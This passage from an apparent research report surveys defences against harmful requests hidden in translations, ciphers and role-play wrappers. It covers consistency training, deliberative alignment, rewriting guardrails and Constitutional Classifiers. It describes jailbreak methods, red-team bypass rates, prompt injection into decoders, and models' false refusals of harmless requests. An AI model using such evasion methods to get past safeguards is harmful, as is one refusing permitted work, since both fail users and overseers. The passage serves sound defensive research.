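| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 73.0 | 53.7 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 | 98.1 | 92.4 |

Standard preference training barely reduced Llama's failures in Swahili, while the new method removed most of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Swahili figures of 98.1% and 92.4% overstate the rate of harmful responses, because the graders also counted irrelevant answers as failures. The model followed instructions so poorly in Swahili that it often wrote something unrelated to the request, which limits how much safety training can help.

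Llama kept its general abilities. Its score for conversation in the six other languages rose from 4.81 to 4.92 out of 10, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems in those languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. However, tests of conversation, knowledge and arithmetic would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions about knives in Bengali.

The results are also weak evidence about new languages, since every language in the table was in the training data. The closest thing to a test of transfer used requests that mix up to ten languages, more than the seven in training. Llama's failure rate on those requests fell from 18.1% to 1.6%. But a model could recognise that a mixed request is harmful from the parts in languages it had trained on, so this doesn't show it would refuse a request written entirely in a new language such as Amharic.

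There is more reason to doubt that safety training carries over to other forms. In 2025, researchers found that training on requests in one structured syntax did not carry over to requests in another.

### The model's own answer as the target

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to prompts that differ only in a certain way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of it.

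The simpler version trains the model on its own answers, so nobody has to write them. The researchers record the model's answer to a clean prompt, such as its refusal of a harmful request. They then add a wrapper, which is extra text such as an instruction to play a character, and train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

Training a model on its own answers also keeps the training data up to date. In an experiment on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, and Gemini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%. If a company changes its rules on refusals, it can record new answers from the updated model instead of rewriting the old ones.

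The second version works on activations. It trains the model to process the wrapped prompt internally as it processed the clean one, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$. The current model (weights $\theta$) processes the wrapped prompt, and the model before training (weights $\theta_0$) processes the clean one. The formula squares the distance between the two lists and averages over all layers and matching positions. If the activations at one position were (2, 1) for the clean prompt and (3, 3) for the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5.

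The matching positions are the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. For example, the clean prompt might be "How do I make pancakes?" and the wrapped prompt "I think pancakes need yeast. How do I make pancakes?" The whole question matches, so training compares the activations at each of its tokens and leaves out the remark about yeast. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match every position, but the model's behaviour became erratic.

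They had some evidence that matching activations would help. When they copied activations from clean prompts into a small model as it read prompts containing a user's wrong opinion, the share of answers that resisted the opinion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

### Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the safety experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on two sets of wrapped requests and the percentage of false refusals on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

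| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildGuardTest | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Matching activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Matching answers | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Answers from an older Gemini | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| Preference training | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |

Matching answers almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Because there were only 105 of those requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 36%, but even 18% is far above the original 1.9%. The rise in false refusals on XSTest, which had 86 requests, could be due to chance. The automatic labels are also less reliable for false refusals than for harmful answers. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the researchers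 agreed with 79% of the false refusal labels and 91% of the harmful answer labels.

The choice of training pairs probably explains much of the problem. Every pair taught the model to refuse a wrapped prompt, so it could lower its training error just by refusing wrapped prompts in general. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would fix this, but they didn't test it. They also note that milder training settings reduce helpfulness less.

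Matching activations protected the model much less but caused few false refusals on WildJailbreak. Training on both targets at once gave about the same results as matching answers alone. The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In a smaller model, matching answers moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though the model's behaviour on them became more alike.

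### Newer forms of consistency training

A model that trains on recorded answers sees only good answers, and never gets feedback on what it would have written itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, corrected this by letting the model answer the altered prompt and then scoring its answer token by token. The scores come from a frozen copy of the model that reads the clean prompt:

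$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, reads the altered prompt $\tilde{x}$, and the frozen copy, $\pi_T$, reads the clean prompt $x$. Both assign a probability to the next token, $y_t$, after the same earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 10%, then $\delta_t$ is about 1.8, and training makes "Sure" less likely after the altered prompt.

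Across three models, this method cut the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers cut it to 11.2%. Training on recorded answers also did more damage to other abilities, lowering one mathematics score by 28 points.

Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The model defended with the new method resisted the attacker about 99% of the time on requests it had not trained on. The size of the new method's advantage is unclear, because they report in the abstract that the older method resisted the attacker 87% of the time, but in the introduction that the attacker succeeded against it on 87% of requests.

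Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two more internal targets. One is the activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. The other is the attention pattern, or how much weight the model gives each earlier token as it processes the current one. They also applied consistency training to new problems, such as prompts that gradually lead a model to adopt a villain's identity.

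Some of the effects carried over to prompts outside the training data. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to ignore biographical facts about Hitler and tested it on 43 other figures, real and fictional. Training it to match answers stopped it from adopting any of their identities. In another test, training on wrapped harmful requests also reduced sycophancy.

The internal methods were less dependable. After a user had rejected a model's work many times in a row, the model sometimes wrote text resembling distress. Matching answers nearly eliminated this, but all three internal methods made it worse and also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A training objective that works on one kind of altered prompt may therefore fail on another.

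### From wrappers to translations and ciphers

These experiments mainly tested wrappers, which surround a request with other text but leave it readable in English. A wrapper can also change what someone is asking for, as role-play often does. The results are encouraging for the general idea, but the experiments didn't measure whether a model judges a request the same way in English and in Swahili.

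Matching activations can't be applied directly to translated prompts, because it needs tokens that appear in both prompts. "How do I make pancakes?" and "Sut ydw i'n gwneud crempogau?" share little beyond the question mark and the markers that close the user's turn, and a Base64 version shares only the markers. Gautam and colleagues line up prompts by the characters they share, so their internal methods have the same limitation.

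Matching activations at the closing markers alone might still be enough for some purposes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who separated harmfulness from refusal inside models, found that activations at the end of the prompt differ mainly according to whether the model is about to refuse. Matching these activations across languages could therefore lead a model that refuses a request in English to refuse it in Welsh too. But they also carry information about the language of the request, so the model might learn to answer Welsh speakers in English.

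Matching answers requires only a pair of prompts and a target, with no shared tokens. The language problem is milder here, and a developer can solve it by translating the recorded answer. On-policy training needs a different fix. If the model answers a Welsh request in Welsh, the frozen copy, given the request in English, will assign the opening words a low probability, even in a good refusal. Training would then discourage the model from starting its answer in Welsh. To prevent this, the copy's prompt would need to include an instruction to answer in Welsh.

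None of these adjustments helps if the model can't read the new form. It can't tell a harmful request in an unreadable cipher from a harmless one, so training will most easily teach it to refuse everything in that cipher. Including harmless requests in both plain text and cipher would discourage this only if the model can decode the cipher. Training on harmless encoded material can also weaken refusals, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

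### Copying a mistake

Consistency training helps only if the original answer is right. If a model helps with a harmful request in plain English, training it to do the same in Welsh makes it more dangerous. If it wrongly refuses an English question about killing a computer process, it will learn to refuse the same question in Welsh. Irpan and colleagues avoided the first problem by filtering out requests that the model had answered unsafely, so a person or another model still has to judge the answers. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

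In the multilingual experiments, Llama's average failure rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2% when Zhao and colleagues used Bengali instead of English as the guide. Even in English, the rate rose from 14.6% to 35.6%.

English is not always the best guide either. For Qwen2.5-7B, which its developers trained heavily on both English and Chinese, the average failure rate was 30.3% with Chinese as the guide and 35.6% with English. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worst in English, so copying English verdicts into every other language would have made those models less safe.

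Developers would do better to choose the guide language separately for each request. They could collect a model's answers to the same request in several languages, check which verdict is correct, and use an answer with that verdict as the target for all the languages. This takes more work than using English throughout, because someone has to settle the cases where the verdicts differ, which are also the cases that matter most for training.

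### Reasoning about a written policy

Both kinds of training described so far teach a model what to do, but not necessarily why. OpenAI took a different approach with o1, one of its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught these models the text of its safety policies.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model that had received no safety training. It gave the model requests with the relevant policy and asked it to reason about how the policy applied. A second model, which was also given the policy, scored the results and filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it had to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the second model judged consistent with the policy.

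In earlier methods, people or models consulted the policy only to label answers as good or bad, and the model being trained had to infer the rules from those labels. With deliberative alignment, the model learns the rules directly and can apply them to requests unlike any in its training data.

In OpenAI's main example, a user sends a question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and tells the model to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question letter by letter and finds that the user has a pornographic website and wants an untraceable payment method for it so that the police can't find them. It then recalls the policy on helping people break the law, notes that the encoding looks like an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses.

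o1 writes the request out in English before judging it, so it doesn't have to apply its policy knowledge to ciphertext. Li and colleagues saw a similar benefit, without any policy training, when models wrote out the decoded request before answering. Much of o1's success in the example may therefore come from restating the request, which a [separate component](#) could also do.

The example is fairly easy, since ROT13 is among the most common ciphers on the web and the user openly says they want to avoid the police. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to safety situations outside the training data, and that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But its summary of the research gives no separate results for unfamiliar languages or encodings, so we can't tell from those claims how well the method handles a new form.

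*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, gives another reason to expect reasoning to help. They sampled several answers to each unfamiliar attack and kept the best one. Safety improved considerably as they drew more samples, which they take as evidence that models have the necessary knowledge but ordinary refusal training doesn't bring it out consistently.

That inference needs a control, because a model that refused 30% of all requests at random, harmful or not, would refuse at least once in eight tries 94% of the time. The result would be more convincing if the same model rarely refused harmless requests in the same style.

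### Where reasoning goes wrong

Reasoning can lead a model to comply as well as to refuse, and Reblitz-Richardson found both effects in GPT-OSS-20B. A model can also reason its way to a conclusion that another part of the prompt suggested. Han and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B after consistency training with recorded answers. When asked how inflation affects savings and told that the answer was C, the model argued plausibly but wrongly that inflation forces households to save more. A model can conclude in the same way that a harmful request is probably for research.

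The language of the reasoning may matter too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, describes a small experiment in which translating the chains of thought in the training data, as well as the prompts, improved the results. Its interpretation, which it does not claim to prove, is that many reasoning models think in the language of the prompt, so a model trained on safety reasoning in English has to do that reasoning in Hindi for the first time when a Hindi speaker writes to it. Models that reason in English whatever the prompt's language would avoid this mismatch, but Sarvam-30B's failures in Indian languages show that reasoning in English is not enough.

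Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that visible reasoning can also leak harmful information and show attackers how a model makes its safety decisions. They want to build the benefits of reasoning into the model's weights so that it doesn't have to write the reasoning out. This could remove the step that helps most with encoded requests, unless the model can also decode them without writing out the result.

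This training also may not fully replace a model's earlier tendencies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, the model before safety training. If that is right, policy reasoning guards against the old behaviour without removing it, and the behaviour could return when a request's form fails to trigger the reasoning.

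### Testing transfer to untrained forms

Another kind of alignment training has also generalized poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, between pretraining and post-training, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Documents about badly behaved systems made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

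These early results are a good reason not to assume transfer, though they don't concern ciphers or translation. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) notes that researchers have evaluated most defences only in English. When they test other languages, they often use the ones they trained on, as Zhao and colleagues did with Swahili and Bengali.

A better experiment would leave whole families of forms out of training. Researchers could train one model on safety examples in French, Hindi and Base64, train another with consistency training on the same forms, and train a third to reason about a policy using only English examples. They would then test all three in Amharic and in an encoding that was not used to train any of them. They would also need to check that each model could read the new forms, and to include a closely matched harmless request for each harmful one in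 every form, to show whether a model had learned to recognise harm or only to treat anything unfamiliar as harmful.

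## Decoding the request first and judging the plain version

Developers can convert each request into one standard form, called the canonical form, and have the model judge that version. The canonical form is usually plain English, because most safety training is in English. If the conversion keeps the meaning, a model that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in Welsh or Base64, without training on refusals in either.

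A reasoning model can decode the request in its own chain of thought and then judge the plain version. A separate decoder also works for models that don't reason, and developers can inspect the text it produces.

### The Structure Rewriting Guardrail

Broomfield and colleagues, who defined M-link safety, also built a safeguard on this idea. Their Structure Rewriting Guardrail has four steps:

1. A rewriting model receives the request, including any images, and restates its core intent as a plain English instruction. Its prompt tells it not to answer the request.
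2. The answering model receives the plain version and replies to it.
3. A separate check decides whether that reply is a refusal. If it is, the user gets the refusal.
4. Otherwise, the system discards the reply, gives the answering model the original request, and sends the user that answer.

Answering the original request protects users from small mistakes in the rewritten version. Someone who asks in Welsh for a fourteen-line poem can still get fourteen lines, even if the rewriter left out the number.

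It also means that the model can refuse either version, so the guardrail can prevent harmful answers but can't correct false refusals. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question in Welsh, it will still refuse after answering the English version. Answering the plain version instead would solve that problem, but every rewriting mistake would then affect the answer.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the answering model. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. The figures are percentages.

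| System | Harmful responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o with the Structure Rewriting Guardrail | 6 | 17 |
| Judgment of the plain version only | 14 | 6 |

The two safeguards prevented about the same share of harmful responses, but NeMo Guardrails blocked far more harmless requests. The last row counts only the decisions made on the plain version. Those decisions let through 14% of the harmful requests, and GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to fewer than half of those. Most of the false refusals came from GPT-4o itself, reacting to the altered requests. The researchers read the responses counted as refusals in the 6% figure and found that the program that detects refusals had mislabeled most of them.

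The drop from 44% to 6% is too large to be chance, but the test was narrow. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and only the two image-based alterations that had worked best against it, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for ciphers or human languages. The harmless requests were 90 everyday tasks, such as writing a thank-you letter after a job interview, each in two altered forms. With so few requests, the rise in false refusals from 13% to 17% could be chance. The tasks were also too ordinary to show whether the rewriter preserves the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.

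### A test with ciphers

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested rewriting on ciphered requests. One model writes five plainer versions of each request. Four small models then score the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version. It blocks the request if any version's average reaches 6, and passes it unchanged if every average is below 3. Otherwise, it adds a warning and lets the answering model decide. If the rewrites scored higher than the original on average, the answering model receives the riskiest rewrite instead of the original.

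The researchers also ran the system without the rewriting step. The table gives percentages for two answering models, one of which is a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refuses requests.

| Answering model | Harmful responses, with rewriting | Harmful responses, without | False refusals, with rewriting | False refusals, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 46.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
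| Llama-3-8B-Uncensored | 15.0 | 36.6 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Rewriting greatly reduced harmful responses without increasing false refusals. DeepSeek probably did better than the uncensored model because it can refuse the doubtful requests that reach it with a warning, while the uncensored model rarely refuses. In an older method, Intention Analysis, the answering model works out the user's aim before replying. With DeepSeek on ciphers, this did almost as well, at 0.8% harmful responses, but it refused 38% of the harmless requests.

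The false refusal rates, however, cover only harmless requests in ordinary English, so a system that blocked every cipher would have scored just as well. The test also needed harmless ciphered requests to show that the rewriter understood the ciphers.

The results also changed erratically with the set-up. When Wang and colleagues added a fifth scoring model, harmful responses from the uncensored model rose from 15% to 34% and false refusals from 8% to 32%. The table shows the best of the set-ups they compared on this cipher test, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

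### Translating before moderating

For human languages, the best evidence comes from research on moderating online comments. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, compared classifiers applied to comments in their original language with classifiers applied to English translations. When no original-language classifier had been trained on similar comments, the best translation pipeline was better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones in 13 of 16 languages. When there was such a classifier, translation was better in only three of seven languages.

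Translating first helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems, so it may widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. But when the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, translating first helped in six of the seven low-resource languages, probably because Llama handles these languages so badly that even a mediocre translation is an improvement.

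Stronger models have less to gain from translating a post before judging it. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then label their own English translations of the same posts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2.4–4.3% of posts in English but not in Urdu, compared with 9.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

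Translation changed many other labels. GPT-4o gave 18.0% of the posts a different label in English, but only 2.4% went from normal to harmful. The rest either switched between hateful and offensive or went from harmful to normal. These figures measure how often the label changed, not whether the new label was more accurate.

The choice of translator can also change the label. Kara-Isitt and colleagues translated 125 posts with two independent programs, Google Translate and the open model NLLB-200. The three stronger models gave the two translations the same label only 77–86% of the time. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely in dialects and mixed-language text, and cautions against treating translation as a neutral first step.

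These studies concern comments, whose tone often decides the label. The label for a harmful request usually depends more on the action it asks for, which may survive translation better than tone does. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* translated 296 harmful requests from English into four lower-resource languages, and an automatic audit found that 93.6–100% kept their harmful intent, depending on the language. But only 202 of the Igbo versions passed a stricter filter, which required three judge models to accept the translation. A decoder translates in the other direction, so its error rates could differ.

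A working system would detect a request's language, translate the request, and then judge the translation. *X-Guard* (2025) describes such a pipeline, which uses a fine-tuned translation model. The pipeline's safety labels were competitive with those of Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier, in the languages that both support.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests into English first when a guard blocks too many harmless steps on non-English requests, but they didn't test this. In their results, rewording an English request changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change in spacing did. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard that was sensitive to either. The translator's exact wording may therefore matter fairly little. To reduce false blocks, though, the guard would have to judge the translation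 instead of the original request. Judging both, as the Structure Rewriting Guardrail does, would leave the existing false blocks in place.

### Summaries of intent and back-translation

Some systems summarise the user's aim instead of producing a complete plain version of the request. *SAID* (2025) has the answering model summarise the aim in one sentence. Its instructions don't suggest that the request might be harmful, because doing so could cause needless refusals. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains a classifier to write a short summary of the user's aim before it labels the request.

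A summary is only useful if it picks out the right part of the request. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) replaced a method that identified the words most relevant to the user's aim with random scores for each word, and the system then often mistook harmful requests for harmless ones. This comparison doesn't show how accurate a summary has to be.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes an earlier defence that infers the request from the model's answer. The model first answers the original request. If it doesn't refuse, a model guesses what request could have produced that answer, and the answering model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses this time, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. If the answer is a pancake recipe, the guess would be something like "How do I make pancakes?", whatever form the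 original request took.

Guessing the request from the model's answer avoids having to decode the request, but only if the answer is readable. If the model replies in the same cipher, the system still has to decode the reply. The guess can also miss the purpose of the request, because many questions could lead to the same answer.

### What the decoder has to read

The decoder must be able to read whatever the answering model can read. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests in an unusual encoding. The decoder recovers 90% of them, and the judge catches 95% of those it recovers. The system then stops 855 requests. Of the other 145, the decoder failed to recover 100 and the judge approved 45.

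Those 100 matter only if the answering model can read them. Let $d$ be the share that the decoder recovers, $j$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $r$ the share of unrecovered requests that the answering model can read. Assuming that it can also read everything the decoder recovers, the share of harmful requests that reach it in a readable form is

$$d(1-j) + (1-d)\,r.$$

| Answering model | $r$ | Harmful requests it can read | With a perfect judge |
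|---|---|---|---|
| About as capable as the decoder | 10% | 55 (5.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Much more capable | 80% | 125 (12.5%) | 80 (8%) |

In the second row, most of the problem would remain even with a perfect judge, so improving the decoder should come first. The final number of harmful answers could be lower in both rows, because the answering model may refuse some requests itself.

For this reason, Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the answering model. Using the same model for both makes $r$ small but not zero. A model may decode a text on one attempt and fail on the next, or get enough of the gist to answer without being able to restate the request accurately. A cheaper decoder saves money but leaves a gap wherever the answering model reads better. (There are also [formal limits](#) on what a filter weaker than the model can catch.)

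### What it has to keep

A decoder must also preserve whatever makes a request harmful or harmless. Zhang and colleagues found a Bengali translation that turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car. If a decoder made the same mistake, the judge would approve the harmless version while the answering model received the original.

Wang and colleagues tell their rewriter not to add new aims or entities and not to soften an aim the user has stated openly. Deciding which details the rewriter may leave out is harder. *SAID* tells the model to ignore background stories, which removes irrelevant fiction. But this can also remove a person's statement that they are locked out of their own house, and without it a question about opening the lock looks more suspicious.

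When only a request's language or encoding has changed, a complete translation is safer than a summary because the decoder doesn't have to decide what matters. Summaries make more sense when the request comes with a lot of other text, but even then the judge should also see the original context.

Even a perfect translation of a message sometimes doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about some chats. The message is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise, so the judge also needs the earlier messages and any available information about the sender.

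Back-translation can catch some mistakes. For its multilingual training data, *CultureGuard* (2025) translates English examples into other languages and back into English, and keeps only those whose safety label does not change. A decoder could translate its English version back into Welsh and compare the result with the original request. This check is nearly exact for Base64, because software can re-encode the decoded text, and any difference beyond spacing or padding reveals an error.

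### What it must not do

The decoder should treat its input as text to convert, even when that text contains instructions. If it answers a question instead of translating it, or follows an instruction to describe the whole message as a request for a pancake recipe, the judge will assess the wrong text.

For standard encodings, developers can use an ordinary conversion program, which can't follow instructions in the text. Translation usually needs a language model, which might follow them. Developers can reduce this risk by marking clearly where the user's text begins and ends, giving the model no tools, and using a second translator to check suspicious cases, but the model may still follow instructions in the text.

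A safety-trained model may also refuse to translate a toxic comment. If the pipeline passes that refusal to the classifier, the classifier evaluates a polite English sentence and approves the comment. *Translate, then Detect* found that further training on translation made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less in every language tested, but improved toxicity detection mainly in high-resource languages. Either way, the software should record a refusal as a failed translation, not as proof of harm.

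### A comparison with computer security

Programmers have long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose a program blocks any file path that starts with "private/". The path "public/../private/diary.txt" leads to the same folder, because ".." means "go up one level", but the program doesn't block it. Programmers solve this by converting every path to its canonical form before checking it.

Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, describes two ways such representations fail. A system may accept several codes for one object, as with the two file paths, or use one code for several objects. Both can happen with requests. Welsh and English versions of a request are two codes for one meaning, and a canonical form replaces both with one version. But if a rewriter removes too much detail, it turns a harmful request and a harmless one into the same sentence, and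 no judge can tell them apart.

The comparison also shows a weakness in answering the original request. The Structure Rewriting Guardrail judges the plain version but answers the original, so the answering model may find something in the original that was missing from the text the judge checked. A careful file program avoids this problem by opening the same path it checked.

Designers of a data format can also allow exactly one code for each object and reject the rest. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum does this with transaction signatures, which would otherwise each have two valid versions. Chatbots can't copy this solution, because English offers many ways to ask the same question and a chatbot that accepted only one of them would be useless. Even in computing, Brömme claims only that enforcing a unique form can make a class of failures harder to exploit, and says that systems need other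 protections too.

### Cost, delay and undecodable text

The Structure Rewriting Guardrail has to produce a rewrite and a trial answer, then check the trial answer for a refusal, before it produces the final answer. A developer can reduce the delay by generating the final answer at the same time and withholding it until the check is finished. The trial answer can often stop after a sentence or two, since most refusals are obvious by then. SRD-GUARD takes more computation because it needs 24 risk scores for every request in addition to the rewrites.

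Most messages to an English-language product are already in plain English, so skipping the rewrite for those would avoid most of the extra processing. But the software must check the whole message before skipping the rewrite, because a mostly English message can contain an encoded passage.

No decoder will recover everything, and blocking whatever it can't decode would be a poor default because programmers routinely paste in image data, encryption keys and file checksums, which contain no hidden sentence. If the answering model can't decode the text either, it can report that or help with the surrounding task without interpreting the text.

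A passage is more worrying when the answering model might be able to process it but the decoder can't. The system can then try a stronger decoder or ask the user to resend the passage in plain text or another language. Resending is a small inconvenience for someone who chose Base64 but a much larger burden for someone who speaks only Igbo. For human languages, developers should therefore pay for a better translator before asking users to switch. In the meantime, they can let the model answer and [check the answer](#) before sending it.

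## Judging the answer instead of the request

A harmful answer is useful only to a reader who can understand it, however the request was written. If a person asks a question in a rare language or a homemade cipher and the model replies in English, a judge that reads only English can assess the reply. The developer doesn't have to decode every form a request might take. The answer is also better evidence of harm than the request, because it contains the information the model provided.

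Judging only the answer fails if the judge can't read the form it is written in. It can also fail when the answer is in plain English. "Yes, two tablets" may be good advice for an adult with a headache and dangerous advice for a baby, and nothing in the reply shows which question it answers. Developers therefore use both output classifiers, which judge the answer alone, and exchange classifiers, which judge it together with the request.

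### Written rules and varied training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a written list of rules, also called a constitution but separate from the one that describes Claude's character. The list includes both permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. Including the permitted subjects helps limit false refusals.

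A model without safety training then writes requests and answers to fit each rule. The developers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and applying known ways around safeguards, often combining several of these changes. The classifiers learn from the same content in many forms, a variety that most safety training doesn't provide.

Anthropic used this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can read the answer as the model writes it, so they may see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it. The input classifier also learned to block requests that try to set up a code for the answer.

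Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that drew detailed answers to nearly all of ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of testing (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), no submitted method drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

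A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the rate of harmful responses to a set of attempts to bypass the safeguards from 86% to under 5%. It also raised the refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The test included 5,681 attempts that used methods and transformations missing from the training data, so it is better evidence of transfer to new forms than most experiments on training the model itself. Sharma and colleagues also kept only attempts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so unreadable requests couldn't inflate the classifiers' results. But the result pools ciphers, translations and many other methods, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers handle any one of them.

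In another comparison, judging the request prevented most of the harmful responses. On a sample of the testers' attempts, Claude's harmful-response rate was about 14% without classifiers, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier was a useful second check, but these results don't show that it could replace the input classifier.

### Judging the whole exchange

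In later testing, some harmful answers got past the output classifier because they made sense only alongside the request, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the request and then repeatedly checks the growing answer together with it, so it would judge an answer like "Yes, two tablets" alongside the question.

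This design used about 50% more compute than the previous one, because a larger model had to check every answer. Anthropic reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the activations of the model writing the answer. The model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

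Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe to call that sentence half harmful, although it is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving each averaged score $\bar z_t$ a weight in training:

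$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful answer are −2, −1 and 2, where a higher score means more harmful, their weights are about 2%, 5% and 94%. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty, provided that the score rises when the harm appears. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

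The table compares the four designs. A method counts as a serious failure if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Cost relative to the first row | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
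| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and the refusal rates are low, but the evidence that exchange classifiers are more robust is weaker because there were so few failures. If the first two designs were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. Combining the three newer designs, all of which judge the exchange, lowers that probability to a little under 5%. The comparison is also rough because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

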